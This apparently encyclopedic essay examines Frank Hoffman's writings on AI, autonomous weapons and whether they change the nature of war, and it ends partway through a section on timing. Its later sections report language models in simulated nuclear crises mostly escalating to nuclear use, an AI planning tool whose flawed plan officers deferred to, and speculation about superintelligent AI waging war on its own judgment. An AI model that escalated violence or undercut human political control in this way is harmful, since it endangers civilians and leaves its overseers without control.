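# Frank G. Hoffman on AI, autonomous weapons and the changing character of war

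## Frank Hoffman's career and the concepts he uses

Frank G. Hoffman is an American strategist, retired Marine officer and former Pentagon official who worked at the US National Defense University until 2024. Since 2017 he has written about how artificial intelligence affects the theory of war, and whether war is still the same thing if machines choose the targets and advise the commanders. Few people in the field doubt that such machines change how armies fight, but they disagree about whether the machines also change what war is. Hoffman takes a middle position. He thinks war will stay violent, political and uncertain, but that machines can change how violent, political and uncertain it is.

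Hoffman argues using the terms of Carl von Clausewitz, a Prussian officer who fought against revolutionary France and Napoleon and wrote the theory of war that Western staff colleges still teach. Some of those terms are ambiguous, and Hoffman adds others of his own.

### Career

Hoffman became a Marine second lieutenant in 1978 and spent eight years as an infantry officer, according to *Dr Frank Hoffman*, his profile at the Royal United Services Institute. He then moved to the reserve, where his last post was in the strategy group of the Commandant, the head of the Marine Corps. He retired from the reserve as a lieutenant colonel in the summer of 2001. He spent most of his working life as a civilian. The Foreign Policy Research Institute, a Philadelphia think tank, says he worked for 30 years as an analyst and concept developer for the Marines and held senior political appointments in the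 Navy and Defense Departments.

Hoffman's earlier reputation rests on his work on hybrid warfare. In *Conflict in the 21st Century*, Hoffman (2007) used the term for wars in which an enemy mixes conventional weapons, guerrilla tactics, terrorism and crime in the same battlespace, and he took Hezbollah's fight against Israel in 2006 as the prototype. Ten years before he announced an age of autonomy, he was sceptical about how much technology could achieve in war. He complained that the Pentagon had spent more than a decade pursuing better sensors, stand-off strikes and information superiority, and that none of it had removed the fog of war. He also insisted that the new wars still fitted Clausewitz's broad theory.

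Hoffman joined the Defense Department's National Defense University in June 2011 and stayed until he retired in 2024, though many web pages, including RUSI's, still list him there. He interrupted that post in 2017–18 to serve as special assistant to Secretary of Defense James Mattis. *Francis Hoffman, PhD*, a profile from GNSI, the University of South Florida's security institute, says he contributed to the 2018 National Defense Strategy. That strategy told the armed forces to anticipate how new technologies would affect the battlefield and how adversaries would use them. So when he defends Pentagon AI policy against its critics, he is partly defending work he contributed to.

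### His writings on AI

Hoffman's main texts on AI and autonomous weapons, in order, are these:

- Winter 2017–18, in the US Army War College journal *Parameters*: *Will War's Nature Change in the Seventh Military Revolution?* (2017), the fullest statement of his theory.
- May 2018, in the online magazine War on the Rocks: *Winter Isn't Coming, but HAL's Grandkids Are* (2018), a review of *Army of None*, Paul Scharre's book on autonomous weapons.
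- November 2018, at West Point: *Healthy Skepticism about the Future of Disruptive Technology and Modern War* (2019), a talk that goes over the same theory in plainer words.
- January 2019, in the journal *Orbis*: *Squaring Clausewitz's Trinity in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* (2019), where he suggests that AI may one day count as a new element in war.
- March 2019, in War on the Rocks: *The Hypocrisy of the Techno-Moralists in the Coming Age of Autonomy* (2019), an attack on technology workers who oppose their employers' military contracts.
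- February 2026, in the newsletter Futura Doctrina: *AI and Critical Thinking* (2026), on AI as an aid to commanders and a possible cause of weaker thinking among future officers.
- June 2026, in the same newsletter: *The Pentagonian Test* (2026), a proposal to add technology and economics to Clausewitz's account of war.

### The nature and the character of war

Hoffman notes that military professionals generally distinguish the nature of war from its character. The nature of war is what sets it apart from a riot or a trade dispute, namely violence between opposing wills, directed by politics and full of uncertainty. The character of war is how people fight wars in a given time and place, and it changes with technology, law and culture.

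Gunpowder shows how much the character of war can change while it remains war. Before cannon, the French would have needed a siege of many months to retake each castle the English held in France. The historian Williamson Murray recounts in *Thoughts on RMAs and the Rise of the West* that by the end of the Hundred Years' War, French artillery could break the walls and force a surrender within days. Builders responded with lower, thicker fortresses, besieging armies grew, and war became far more expensive.

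Like the Marine Corps' basic manual, *Warfighting*, Murray holds that weapons and tactics always change but friction, chance and uncertainty never do. Hoffman's one-sentence definition of war's nature instead names violence, the interaction of opposing wills, and politics, and he brings in chance and friction separately. The two lists are compatible, but a machine's effect on war's nature depends on which features one has in mind. A machine that never tires or panics might reduce some of the uncertainty in a battle without affecting its political direction. One that fires before any minister can respond does more to weaken political direction than to reduce uncertainty.

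Clausewitz wrote of an "objective" and a "subjective" nature of war, which correspond roughly to the modern terms "nature" and "character". Because both are kinds of nature in his usage, the distinction between them is less sharp than the modern terms suggest.

### The trinity

Clausewitz described war as a trinity, the interplay of three forces. The first is passion, or "primordial violence, hatred, and enmity" in the standard translation. The second is chance, together with the creativity of the commander who has to deal with it. The third is reason, in the form of the policy that the war is supposed to serve. Hoffman labels these forces irrational, nonrational and rational, respectively.

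All three are at work in every war, but their proportions vary. Clausewitz thought a theory that left one out, or that set a fixed relationship between them, would be "totally useless", and he used the image of magnets to convey their constant pull. Hoffman objects, in 2026 as he had in 2017, to drawing the trinity as a triangle, because its fixed sides imply the kind of fixed relationship Clausewitz warned against.

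Each force is also loosely linked to an actor. The Clausewitz scholar Terence Holmes summarises the passage as saying that passion mainly concerns the people, chance mainly concerns the commander and the army, and policy is the business of the government. Readers often mistake these actors for the trinity itself. The American general Colin Powell did so when he described the military, the government and the people as the legs of a triad, all of which a country must engage to sustain a war. Hoffman sensibly treats the actors as secondary, since soldiers feel passion too and irrational motives influence even the most deliberate policy-making.

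The distinction matters a great deal when robots fight. If the trinity consisted of people, army and government, an army of machines would seem to remove one of its parts, and one could declare Clausewitz obsolete. Hoffman treats the trinity as a set of forces, so he asks how much passion, chance and reason remain when machines do more of the fighting, and which of them gains at the expense of the others. He still uses the actors as a convenient way to sort his answers, so his points about passion are usually about the public.

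### Friction and coup d'oeil

Friction is Clausewitz's word for the accidents, errors and confusion that make action in war harder than it looks on paper. He wrote in *On War* that "Everything is very simple in War, but the simplest thing is difficult." A ten-mile march looks easy on a map, but the order may arrive late, it may rain, a tired company may take the wrong road, and the enemy may not be where he was expected. He added that people without personal experience of war cannot see where the difficulty lies. Friction belongs with chance in Clausewitz's trinity, and it is a natural test for any technology said to make war predictable.

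Commanders deal with friction partly through *coup d'oeil* (French for "glance"), a quick, intuitive grasp of a situation. Clausewitz described it as the rapid recognition of a truth that most minds would miss or would reach only after long study. He held that it came from a talent for judgment, exercised on real people and things, and that no "apparatus of scientific formulas and mechanics" could produce it.

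AI challenges that last claim most, and Hoffman coined the term *cyber d'oeil* for what may come next, a commander's intuition supported, or partly replaced, by AI. It is not entirely clear how much of that intuition he expects AI to replace. In the 2017 article, Hoffman wrote that AI would rarely displace a commander's intuition entirely, but then wrote that cyber d'oeil would replace human intuition "or at least" augment it. By the West Point talk a year later, he had settled on the milder version, in which AI could augment the human's judgment and the data supports the decision.

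### Autonomy

Hoffman takes his definition of autonomy from the Defense Science Board (2016), a committee that gives the Pentagon independent advice. An autonomous system can put together different courses of action and choose among them to reach a goal, using its own knowledge of the world, itself and the situation. The Board contrasts this with automation, where a system follows fixed rules and cannot deviate from them. It adds that no machine or person is strictly autonomous, because somebody always delegates a decision within limits. The Board therefore often prefers to speak of autonomous capabilities.

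The definition covers software as well as machines. The Defense Science Board describes software such as planning tools and expert advisers as autonomy "at rest", and robots and vehicles as autonomy "in motion". Hoffman worries about both the program that advises a general and the drone that picks a target. According to the Board, people still steered the vast majority of the Pentagon's robots and unmanned vehicles by remote control in 2016, when Hoffman began to write on the subject.

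The term "autonomous weapon" is narrower and means a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Hoffman's earliest example is a German torpedo of the Second World War that homed in on sound. It arguably counts as a crude autonomous weapon because it found its target unaided, but by the Board's standard it was merely automated, since it composed no courses of action and understood nothing. Hoffman does not mention this discrepancy. His description of Aegis and Patriot, the American missile-defence systems, as having degrees of autonomy is easier to defend. The distinction matters because a machine that reasons about a situation raises rather different problems for Clausewitz than a machine that simply fires by itself.

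### The seven military revolutions

Hoffman thinks autonomy belongs among the few historical changes that count as military revolutions. The idea of a "military revolution" goes back to a 1955 lecture by the British historian Michael Roberts, who argued that Sweden under King Gustavus Adolphus had replaced the old ways of organising armies and fighting battles. Murray and Knox (2001), in *Thinking about revolutions in warfare*, trace the debate that followed and reserve the term for changes that remake society and the state as well as armies. They call smaller clusters of new weapons, tactics, doctrine or organisation, whose effects stay within the armed forces, "revolutions in military affairs", or RMAs. The Modern War Institute's *On the Precipice of a New Era of Warfare*, an essay by the historian and Army officer John F. Morris, explains the difference clearly.

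Knox and Murray counted five military revolutions in Western history and treated the information age as a sixth still under way. Hoffman added a seventh, and his 2017 table lists several effects of each revolution.

| No. | Military revolution | One effect in Hoffman's table |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Westphalian state system (17th century) | Taxes and banking to finance wars |
| 2 | French Revolution | Large armies raised by conscription |
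| 3 | Industrial Revolution | Mass production |
| 4 | First and Second World Wars | Combined arms, with different kinds of forces fighting together |
| 5 | Nuclear weapons and missiles | Intercontinental ballistic missiles |
| 6 | Information Revolution | Instant global reach |
| 7 | Autonomous Revolution | Swarms of robotic vehicles |

Following Knox and Murray, Hoffman holds that the effects of each military revolution add to those of earlier ones and never entirely displace them. A state with nuclear missiles, for example, still needs taxes. He says the autonomous revolution merges the industrial and information revolutions by combining machines with computers. He takes his threshold for the new era from the writer Manuel De Landa, who predicted in 1991 that it would begin once a machine had the responsibility of telling friend from foe. In 2017 Hoffman thought that era was approaching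 fast, and at West Point he told his audience that they were entering it.

The numbering is less settled than it looks in a table. In a 2021 paper, Murray still counted five great upheavals, which he now called military-social revolutions. He included information technology and communications in the fifth, which he said began towards the end of the Second World War and is still under way, so his count has no sixth or seventh revolution.

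It is also not clear that the last row of Hoffman's table describes a military revolution. Taxation and conscription changed what states were, but for the autonomous revolution he lists equipment and software: autonomous weapons, swarms, self-organising defences, data analytics and learning programs. By Knox and Murray's definition, that could easily be an RMA. His row for the world wars has the same problem, since it includes bombers and aircraft carriers, though the table is only a sketch. At West Point Hoffman did claim that autonomy will recast society and the state, as a military revolution would, but he was making a prediction about something that had hardly started in 2018.

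Hoffman describes military revolutions as uncontrollable, unpredictable and unforeseeable, so it is hard to see how anyone could predict one. He seems to have recognized this difficulty, since he introduced the seventh revolution at West Point as "my own thought experiment into the unknowable future".

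## The argument from theory: can war's nature change?

A military revolution could remake states and armies without changing the nature of war. In his 2017 article, Hoffman asks whether autonomy will change war's nature and answers that it will, but only by degree. He has since proposed that AI may someday become a new element of war, and also that technology was an element all along. These proposals are hard to reconcile with his 2017 answer and with each other.

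### The dispute Hoffman entered

The claim that war's nature was about to change came from Robert Work, a former Marine officer who was then deputy secretary of defense and the Pentagon's leading advocate of AI. According to Breaking Defense's *War Without Fear* (2017), Work told an AI conference that he had "sinned". Everyone in the military agreed that AI and robots would change how armies fight, but he was coming to believe "very, very deeply" that they would also change the nature of war. He joked that he had waited to say so until his boss, James Mattis, was out of the country.

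Work took his reasons from Clausewitz. He described war's nature as a collision of will, fear, uncertainty and chance, and asked what happens to fear when unmanned systems do much of the fighting. He also expected learning machines to give more commanders coup d'oeil. But he thought surprise would be "endemic", because the quality of an enemy's AI becomes clear only in battle, whereas an observer can guess what a new Russian tank will do by watching it cross Red Square. After leaving office, he again said in Axios's *An insider's view of "algorithmic warfare"* (2021) that AI would change war's nature and remove "some of the uncertainty".

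Hoffman contrasts Work with two writers who hold that war's nature is fixed. The strategist Colin Gray wrote that nothing essential changes in the nature and function of war. Williamson Murray argued that no amount of computing power can make it possible to anticipate how an enemy will adapt. Gray was blunter in a 2006 book, blaming the opposite view on "some confused theorists" (quoted in Compagnoni, *Will Artificial General Intelligence Change the Nature of War?*, 2023).

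Murray's objection does not really answer Work's claim, and they could both be right. Murray denies that computers can eliminate uncertainty, but Work said only that they would reduce some of it and that the rest would be different. Hoffman saw that the two sides were using different standards, and he asked what "change" has to mean. If war's nature changes only when one of its elements disappears, hardly anything could change it, and Hoffman suspects this standard is too high.

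### Change by degree

Hoffman gets his lower standard from Antulio Echevarria, a historian at the US Army War College who edited *Parameters* when it published Hoffman's article. Echevarria (2003) explains in *Globalization and the Nature of War* that Clausewitz's "objective" and "subjective" natures of war constantly affect each other. A new weapon can raise or lower the amount of violence or uncertainty, though it will probably never eliminate either. The tendencies within war can also change in intensity, proportion and role.

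Hoffman argues that AI and autonomous weapons change how armies fight, which affects how much passion, chance and political control a war contains. Because these forces make up war's nature, he concludes that a change in war's character can change its nature by degree, without removing any of them.

This seems right to me as far as it goes.

But the reasoning applies to any technology and can support opposite conclusions. Echevarria used it to conclude that globalization was strengthening political control, because leaders could now follow and steer operations in real time. Hoffman expects faster weapons to weaken that control. Echevarria also reached the more conservative conclusion that war remained "essentially Clausewitzian".

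### The chameleon

Hoffman finds further support in a sentence from Clausewitz. In the familiar 1976 English translation by Michael Howard and Peter Paret, war is more than a chameleon that "slightly adapts its characteristics" to each case, which a hasty reader could take to mean that only war's appearance changes. Hoffman prefers a version in which war "alters its nature somewhat in each particular case", and cites the historian Hew Strachan, who pointed out that Clausewitz's own word was *Natur*.

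Hoffman credits the second version to Werner Hahlweg, but Hahlweg edited the German text, and the same English wording appears in Echevarria's 2003 study. This error does not affect the argument. In *Revisiting the Translators and Translations of Clausewitz's On War*, Melvin also criticizes Howard and Paret's translation for "a number of unfortunate mistranslations."

Still, Hoffman reads too much into the sentence. He thinks it supports the idea that war can escalate into a "substantially different form", but the version he prefers has "somewhat". Clausewitz also used "nature" for both the objective and the subjective side of war, so we can't tell from the word alone which of them changes. In Echevarria's more useful reading, war is *more* than a chameleon because a chameleon changes its colour but keeps the same organs, while in war the proportions of the inner forces change too.

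Better evidence appears in an article that Hoffman does not cite, although it came out a few months before his own. *War's Changing Character and Varying Nature* (Echevarria, 2017) shows that Clausewitz himself wrote that the nature of war had changed, in two documents he drafted on behalf of fellow Prussian officers in 1812 and 1813. In his account, governments before the French Revolution fought cautiously for small stakes, and the people took little part. The Revolution put the whole citizenry behind the war effort and made war far more hostile. Years later, in *On War*, he called war's nature "composite" and "variable". Echevarria concludes that usually only war's character varies, but that occasionally its entire nature changes. Prussia's leaders failed to notice such a change in 1806, and Napoleon humiliated them.

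So Clausewitz is a poor authority for the view that war's nature never changes. He is less helpful on whether machines can change it, because the change he described came from politics, at a time when weapons were developing slowly. Hoffman predicts that robots will make wars with small stakes and little public involvement more likely, which would partly reverse the change the French Revolution brought.

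### Two claims in one article

By Gray's standard, Hoffman contradicts himself within a page. He closes his analysis by writing that autonomy "will change the nature of war in several ways", but under his next heading, "The Unchanging Elements", he says that politically directed violence will remain war's most enduring aspect.

Both statements can be true if "nature" covers both the elements that every war contains and their relative strength. Autonomy changes only their relative strength. The abstract of Hoffman's 2019 *Orbis* article, *Squaring Clausewitz's Trinity in the Age of Autonomous Weapons*, supports this reading. He writes that the essential elements "are always present" but that social and technological change will alter them.

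One passage in the 2017 article poses a difficulty for this argument. Hoffman asks whether decisions at machine speed would delegate, weaken or eliminate political direction, and whether that would change war's nature or just its conduct. He does not fully answer. His summary mentions only a weaker role for politics, but eliminating politics would change war's nature, because politics is part of his definition of war. His confidence that this will not happen depends on people continuing to direct wars, write the code and field the machines.

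A change of degree may just be a change of character under another name. Garard and Friedman (2019), in *Clausewitzian Alchemy and the Modern Character of War*, hold that war's nature is not changing, but that "the dominant relationships between the components of its nature" are. Hoffman's view is very close to theirs, except that he calls this a change in war's nature.

Echevarria (2008), in *Dueling Natures*, had already called the modern distinction between war's nature and its character illusory, because English dictionaries give the two words much the same meaning. He added that if war's nature were fixed, all wars would follow one pattern and we could predict who would win. That does not follow, since football matches are unpredictable even though the rules are fixed. But he was right that people who call war's nature unchanging usually mean that certain tendencies occur in every war,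 and that those tendencies can fluctuate "sometimes wildly". He was willing to say that war has "an unchanging nature that is itself changeable", though he admitted that this was awkward.

Much of the dispute is therefore about words. Hoffman's claim is also rather weak as it stands. If war's nature changes somewhat in every case, it also changed in every war before computers, and autonomy is not special. To show that autonomy is special, he would need to show a lasting shift across most wars, like the one Clausewitz saw after 1789, and he does not say how large the shift would have to be.

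The best defence of Hoffman's wording is that beliefs about war's nature affect practical decisions. Echevarria recalls that in the 1990s airpower enthusiasts expected information technology to lift the fog of war, which would allow the United States to keep smaller reserves. Advocates of land and sea power replied that war's nature could not change, so the reserves had to stay. Similarly, an official who thinks war is political by nature may assume that political control will continue without effort. On Hoffman's account, governments can lose it gradually.

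### A new element?

In the *Orbis* abstract, Hoffman goes further than he did in 2017. He writes that AI will bring a new source of rationalism into war and alter the existing relationship within the trinity. He suggests that in a few decades theorists might have to count the machines' "rational calculation and genius" as a separate element. Adding an element would be a change of kind, and even someone who applies Gray's standard would have to take it seriously.

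But the trinity already contains reason, which belongs to policy, and genius, which belongs to the commander who deals with chance. A better source of calculation is not obviously a new element, any more than a better-educated general staff would be. The proposal makes more sense if the machine's reasoning belongs to neither the government nor the commander. Software that advises a general would not qualify, but a system that made strategy on its own judgment might.

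Other writers draw the line in about the same place. In *Strategic Theory and Clausewitz's Trinitarian Test*, Milevski (2026) argues that any theory of strategy must take account of all three forces in the trinity. He says Russia's plan for invading Ukraine in 2022 failed this test because it ignored Ukrainian hostility and left no room for accidents. He sees virtually nothing on the horizon that could free strategists from these forces, except AI "capable of doing strategy", which he thinks could be a truly alien intelligence. He leaves open how plausible such AI is.

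Alloui-Cros (2022), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Change the Nature of War?*, argues more firmly that AI changes only war's character. He points out that automation is old, since a landmine also works without human intervention, and that AI cannot handle dissent or the will to resist. He agrees with Work that AI could improve a commander's coup d'oeil. But he acknowledges that his conclusion holds only as long as humans stay in control and can reject the machine's proposals.

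Compagnoni replies that Alloui-Cros is probably right about existing systems, but asks about an artificial general intelligence that is both conscious and far more intelligent than people. As a commander, it would face almost no friction. Two such commanders might calculate who would win and destroy their own resources accordingly, without fighting a battle. If people used a superintelligent system that was not conscious, policy might lose much of its influence once the war had started. Compagnoni concludes that in extreme cases one or two elements of the trinity could collapse, and passion might be the only constant. That would meet even the strict standard that Hoffman thought too high. A war that such machines fought among themselves for their own reasons would have its own nature.

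Strachan (2026), in *War and Technology*, also treats general AI as a special case. He argues that new technology has historically changed battles without overturning the principles of war, but he now lists the prospect of general AI among three developments that may amount to a real revolution, alongside tactical nuclear weapons and software for combining operations in several domains.

The boundary between present and general AI has moved since 2022, when Alloui-Cros could describe military AI as systems that excel at a single task. In 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran three leading language models through 21 simulated nuclear crises (de Roucy-Rochegonde, *L'Intelligence artificielle change-t-elle la nature de la guerre ?*, 2026). The games led to tactical nuclear use 95% of the time, and the models tried to de-escalate after an enemy strike in only 18% of cases. General-purpose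 models can already act as strategists, at least in a simulation, but whether they do it well enough for Milevski's exception to apply is a separate question.

De Roucy-Rochegonde's argument does not depend on superintelligence. She thinks AI changes war's nature by changing the people who wage it. Operators have too much data and too little time to question the machine's suggestions, and they lose the skills they hand over to it, until they exercise their will only by approving those suggestions. Since war is an act of human will, she argues, war changes with them. This fits Hoffman's worry, in his February 2026 essay, that AI may weaken the thinking of future officers. But the change she describes looks like another change of degree, at least until the approval becomes a pure formality.

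These are rival positions more than replies to Hoffman. Milevski cites him, but for the idea that a strategy is a theory of how to succeed. Alloui-Cros, Compagnoni and de Roucy-Rochegonde do not cite him, and Garard and Friedman name no opponent in their abstract.

### From three elements to five

In *The Pentagonian Test*, Hoffman adapts an argument by the strategist Michael Handel and adds technology and economics to Clausewitz's trinity, which gives war five "magnets" instead of three. He objects that Clausewitz built the model from moral and psychological forces and left out material ones. Clausewitz compared the spirit and will of men to a sharpened blade and physical strength to its wooden hilt, and he used wrestling to show that people can fight without weapons. Hoffman attributes the omission to the period, because Clausewitz had seen political upheaval transform war but had not seen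 large-scale industry. Hoffman now considers a theory that ignores finance, production and technology "just as useless" as one that ignores passion or policy.

This reason differs from the one he gave in 2019, when the new element was to come from a new development, machines that reason. In 2026 he is correcting an omission that was there from the start. If technology was always an element of war, AI is a recent development in an old element rather than a new element, and its effect is once again a matter of degree. Hoffman could keep both proposals by treating machine reasoning as something other than technology, but he would then need to add a sixth magnet.

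The larger model also undermines Hoffman's original distinction between war's nature and its character. In 2017 he listed technology among the influences on war's character. If technology is part of war's nature instead, every new weapon changes that nature by definition. He had also defined war's nature as what sets war apart from other things, and a steelworks has technology and economics too. By that definition, though, chance and policy would not belong either, since only violence really sets war apart. A better objection is that passion, chance and policy act on the people making decisions, whereas money and weapons are mostly the means available to them. Hoffman could reply that what leaders can afford affects what they decide to fight for.

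Three months before Hoffman's essay appeared, Milevski had written that some theories may be more exhaustively accurate than the trinity but lack its eloquence and parsimony. He also cited the mathematician Henri Poincaré's finding that three forces are enough to make an object's motion unpredictable. Since three forces can already explain why war is uncertain, two more would have to explain something that those three cannot, such as why a state with the better army can still lose to one with the bigger economy.

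## The forecast: what autonomous systems do to war, and the record so far

Hoffman expected autonomous systems to have particular effects on war, whether or not those effects change its nature, and there are now some years of evidence to test his predictions against. In the 2017 article and the 2018 West Point talk, he considered how the machines would affect each of Clausewitz's three forces. He gave few dates and no numbers, so hardly any of his predictions could be proved completely wrong. But he usually explained how an effect would come about, and those explanations are easier to check.

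### Passion

Hoffman starts with propaganda. Governments have long tried to inflame or calm their own people and those of their enemies, but software can send far more messages and tailor them to each reader. People who get their news from social media are easy to reach this way. He thinks small actors might gain the most, because they could have a large strategic effect with few resources.

He also expected robots to make the public care less. If machines do the fighting, fewer families have someone at the front, and people may lose interest in both the war and the armed forces. Governments would then find it easier to start and sustain "cabinet wars", limited wars over minor interests. But a public used to robot wars might see any need to send soldiers as proof that policy had failed, so governments could find it harder to send troops even as it became easier to send machines.

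Hoffman expects propaganda to raise public feeling and robots to lower it, but he does not say which effect would be stronger, so almost any public mood would fit his forecast. The claim about casualties is more useful because it depends on whether machines have replaced people in the fighting.

Both armies in Ukraine use drones on an enormous scale, but soldiers still hold the ground and die in great numbers, and Ukrainian society is not detached from the war. Hoffman predicted that robotic wars would be long because few people would die. The war in Ukraine has been long, but not for that reason. So we can learn little from it about a country that can fight without risking its own people.

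The 2026 strikes on Iran come closer to that case, since a country that attacks from the air exposes few of its own soldiers. But crewed bombers and cruise missiles offered the same advantage long before AI. Evidence that software helped planners find targets faster would bear only on how they carried out the strikes. To show that autonomy made the war easier to start, one would need to know what the leaders would have decided without it.

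### Chance

Hoffman expected AI to affect chance in war by removing some sources of friction and adding others. Small units should make fewer mistakes caused by fatigue and fear, and AI at headquarters should notice small changes in large databases and correct for human biases. But if an enemy has tampered with the database, the headquarters may miscalculate badly. Machines also break down, algorithms degrade, and a system that learns may adapt in ways its commander never intended. He warned that a country's own robots could interact unpredictably with each other.

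Ordinary computers have already caused some of these problems. In *Artificial Intelligence in War*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) describe military staff who struggle to connect systems, negotiate access to data and fix configuration glitches. Lindsay had earlier found that tools meant to reduce uncertainty had become new sources of it. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect AI to make this worse because it will add complexity to operations and data systems.

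The war in Ukraine supports Hoffman's point that opponents will deliberately create uncertainty. Each side jams the radio links between the other's drones and their pilots. Engineers have responded with fibre-optic cables and software that guides a drone over the last stretch without a pilot. Hoffman did not foresee that friction would lead to autonomy as well as result from it.

Hoffman predicted that AI would speed up learning, because a system could update itself after every engagement and pass on what it learned. In his February 2026 essay, he again suggested that automated data collection could help armies adapt as quickly as the fighting in Ukraine demands. This seems plausible, but the enemy can also adapt faster, which may leave both armies as uncertain as before.

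His general forecast, that friction would survive brilliant machines, has held up well. It was also the safest one he made.

### Reason and the speed of decisions

Hoffman worried most about speed. Cyberattacks and hypersonic missiles leave leaders less time to decide, and he quoted a prediction by General James Cartwright that future decision cycles would last microseconds. He borrowed the term "hyperwar" from John Allen, a retired general, and Amir Husain, for fighting at a pace that only machines can match. (Both of Hoffman's texts mention vehicles that move faster than the speed of light. He evidently meant sound.)

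Suppose, for illustration, that a missile flies at 1.7 km per second, about five times the speed of sound, and a ship first sees it 30 km away. It will arrive in about 18 seconds. If the crew wants to destroy it 10 km from the ship with an interceptor that averages 1 km per second, the interceptor needs 10 seconds to get there. The missile reaches that point in almost 12 seconds, so the crew has less than two seconds to decide, which is barely enough time for a sailor and too little to involve a minister.

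At West Point, Hoffman asked whether a "man on the loop", who supervises a weapon and can intervene but does not approve each attack, is "a nice ethical artifact that is fatal in future contests". He answered that leaders must delegate authority in advance, but he feared that this would push decisions to lower levels and weaken political direction.

In the missile example, though, political control comes earlier. A government can decide in peacetime that the ship may fire at anything approaching above a certain speed on a certain course. Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that when people can define the conditions for an action precisely, one judgment can cover many cases, and organisations have more reason to concentrate decisions at the top. That is nearly the opposite of Hoffman's prediction. A minister who writes the firing rule may have more control over the ship than one who relies on the captain's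 discretion.

This works only for situations the minister foresaw. Political control is therefore weakest in unexpected situations, where politics often matters most. Goldfarb and Lindsay regard automation as risky when the goal is clear but the data are poor, because a machine may then fire on civilians or friendly forces. A ship with 18 seconds of radar data could easily be in that position. The rule also won't reflect a ceasefire that began an hour ago unless somebody updates it.

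The time pressure also depends on the sensors. If the same ship had seen the missile 300 km away, the crew would have had more than two and a half minutes. A decision to retaliate can usually wait longer than a decision to shoot down a missile. Hoffman accepted a similar distinction at West Point, where he said governments should not be expected to let an algorithm decide whether to go to war.

He also predicted there that civilian leaders might come to favor the calculations of their "preferred algorithm assistant" over the advice of their generals. This prediction deserves more attention than he gave it, because the change could happen over months, in peacetime, and no rule about when weapons may fire would prevent it.

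### Cyber d'oeil and System 3

Hoffman's most original forecast is cyber d'oeil, which he expected at every level of war. At West Point, he explained it with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive System 1 thinking and slow, deliberate System 2 thinking. He proposed a "System 3", in which a person and a machine work together to get the most out of both.

Hoffman did not explain how they would divide the work, so System 3 is more a hope than a theory. His one hint is in the 2017 article, where he wrote that the hard part is building a system that recognizes when to break its own rules, and that the human genius of warfare lies in that decision.

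In *AI and Critical Thinking*, Hoffman expects that AI will soon draft and compare courses of action, warn commanders when a critical assumption no longer holds, and keep track of risks. He also hopes that a good language model could counter groupthink among officers, who often share a background and defer to rank. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) examines one such tool, an experimental system called COA-GPT that generates several courses of action for a staff.

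Hunter and Bowen (2023), two British-based scholars, think this whole line of thought is mistaken. In *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general*, published in the *Journal of Strategic Studies*, they argue that machine learning relies on inductive logic, which generalises from past cases, while war demands abductive logic, which means guessing at the best explanation of something puzzling. To take an invented example, a program trained on records of many quiet roads may classify a quiet road as safe, while an officer may wonder whether the villagers have heard about an ambush. Hunter and Bowen hold that neither more data nor more computing power can turn induction into abduction, in tactics as well as strategy. They cite Hoffman's article several times, including the page on cyber d'oeil.

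Their argument would be decisive if its premise were true of all learning systems. That premise was easier to believe in 2023, before AI models solved famous open problems in mathematics, which is hard to describe as repeating old patterns. But the practical worry remains even if the claim about logic is wrong, because a guess about an enemy's intentions, unlike a mathematical proof, can't be checked until it is too late.

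Goldfarb and Lindsay have a better argument, because it does not depend on claims about what machines can never do. They separate prediction (filling in missing information) from judgment (deciding what outcomes are worth). Just as people buy more butter when bread gets cheaper, organisations need more judgment when AI makes prediction easier. In war, good data and clear judgment are often missing. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, conclude that greater reliance on AI will make people more important in war. In an earlier essay, they add that a junior leader may need to be a "talented hacker" as well as a Clausewitzian genius, to reprogram systems when something unforeseen happens.

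This is more a limit on cyber d'oeil than an objection to it. A general could use a program to predict where the enemy will probably be tomorrow, but not to decide whether the town is worth the lives that would be lost taking it. Hoffman agrees that people will be more valuable than before. He disagrees with Goldfarb and Lindsay mainly about speed. They question whether AI will make war faster, since an enemy facing a good prediction machine will try to change the problem the machine is solving, and they think wars could become longer and less decisive.

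### Evidence from exercises and interviews

Two exercises at the US Army War College come close to testing Hoffman's hopes. In *AI Command and Staff*, Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) describe a wargame on 18 July 2025 in which one team had Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran the language model GPT-4o on a classified network. The team asked Donovan for a plan as soon as the organisers allowed it. The plan looked valid but ignored resource limits. The players noticed the flaw half an hour into the game, and even then one of them defended the plan by saying, "The machine said it was okay." According to Wilcox and Metcalf, the team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

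In the other exercise, on 1 July 2025, student strategists had to propose an American response to a Chinese cyberattack. They never considered Taiwan, and Donovan did not suggest it. Wilcox and Metcalf see this as a failure of abductive logic, and say that no amount of prompting will help if the model is limited.

That conclusion is too strong. The students missed Taiwan too, and the facilitator noticed the omission after seeing earlier classes make it, which is ordinary induction. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal. They do not report how often such failures happen or how a similar team would have done without AI, and GPT-4o was already an old model by late 2026. But the exercises do count against two of Hoffman's hopes, that AI would catch bad assumptions and that it would counter groupthink, because Donovan supplied a bad assumption and went along with the groupthink.

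The sociologist Anthony King finds in *AI, Automation, and War* (2025) that AI is not going to replace human commanders and combatants. He interviewed 123 insiders in the American, British and Israeli military-tech world, according to Jacobin's *Killer Robots and the Fetish of Automation* (2026). His finding fits Hoffman's milder version of cyber d'oeil, in which AI supports a commander's intuition. Interviews are good evidence of how people use these systems and what they expect from them, but weaker evidence of how much a tired officer defers to a system, since the officer may not know. They also cannot show what later systems will do.

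Hoffman would probably reply to these critics that people stay in charge. In the February 2026 essay, Hoffman wrote that the human commander "should remain the dominant partner". That addresses the fear that machines will take command, but not Hunter and Bowen's doubt that AI is much use in command. Nor does it address the first wargame, in which the team could have rejected the plan at any time but went half an hour without doing so. Hoffman also agrees with those who expect agents that "actively pursue campaign objectives alongside humans". Commanders will find it harder to stay dominant over such agents than over systems that only answer questions.

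### How soon

Hoffman was too cautious about timing. In 2017, he wrote that deep-learning AI was "at least a decade or more away." This was odd, because a few pages earlier he had described a program that worked out its own strategies for the game of Go in three days. At West Point he said more carefully that autonomy beyond narrow, task-specific applications was at least a decade or two away, which means 2028 at the earliest.

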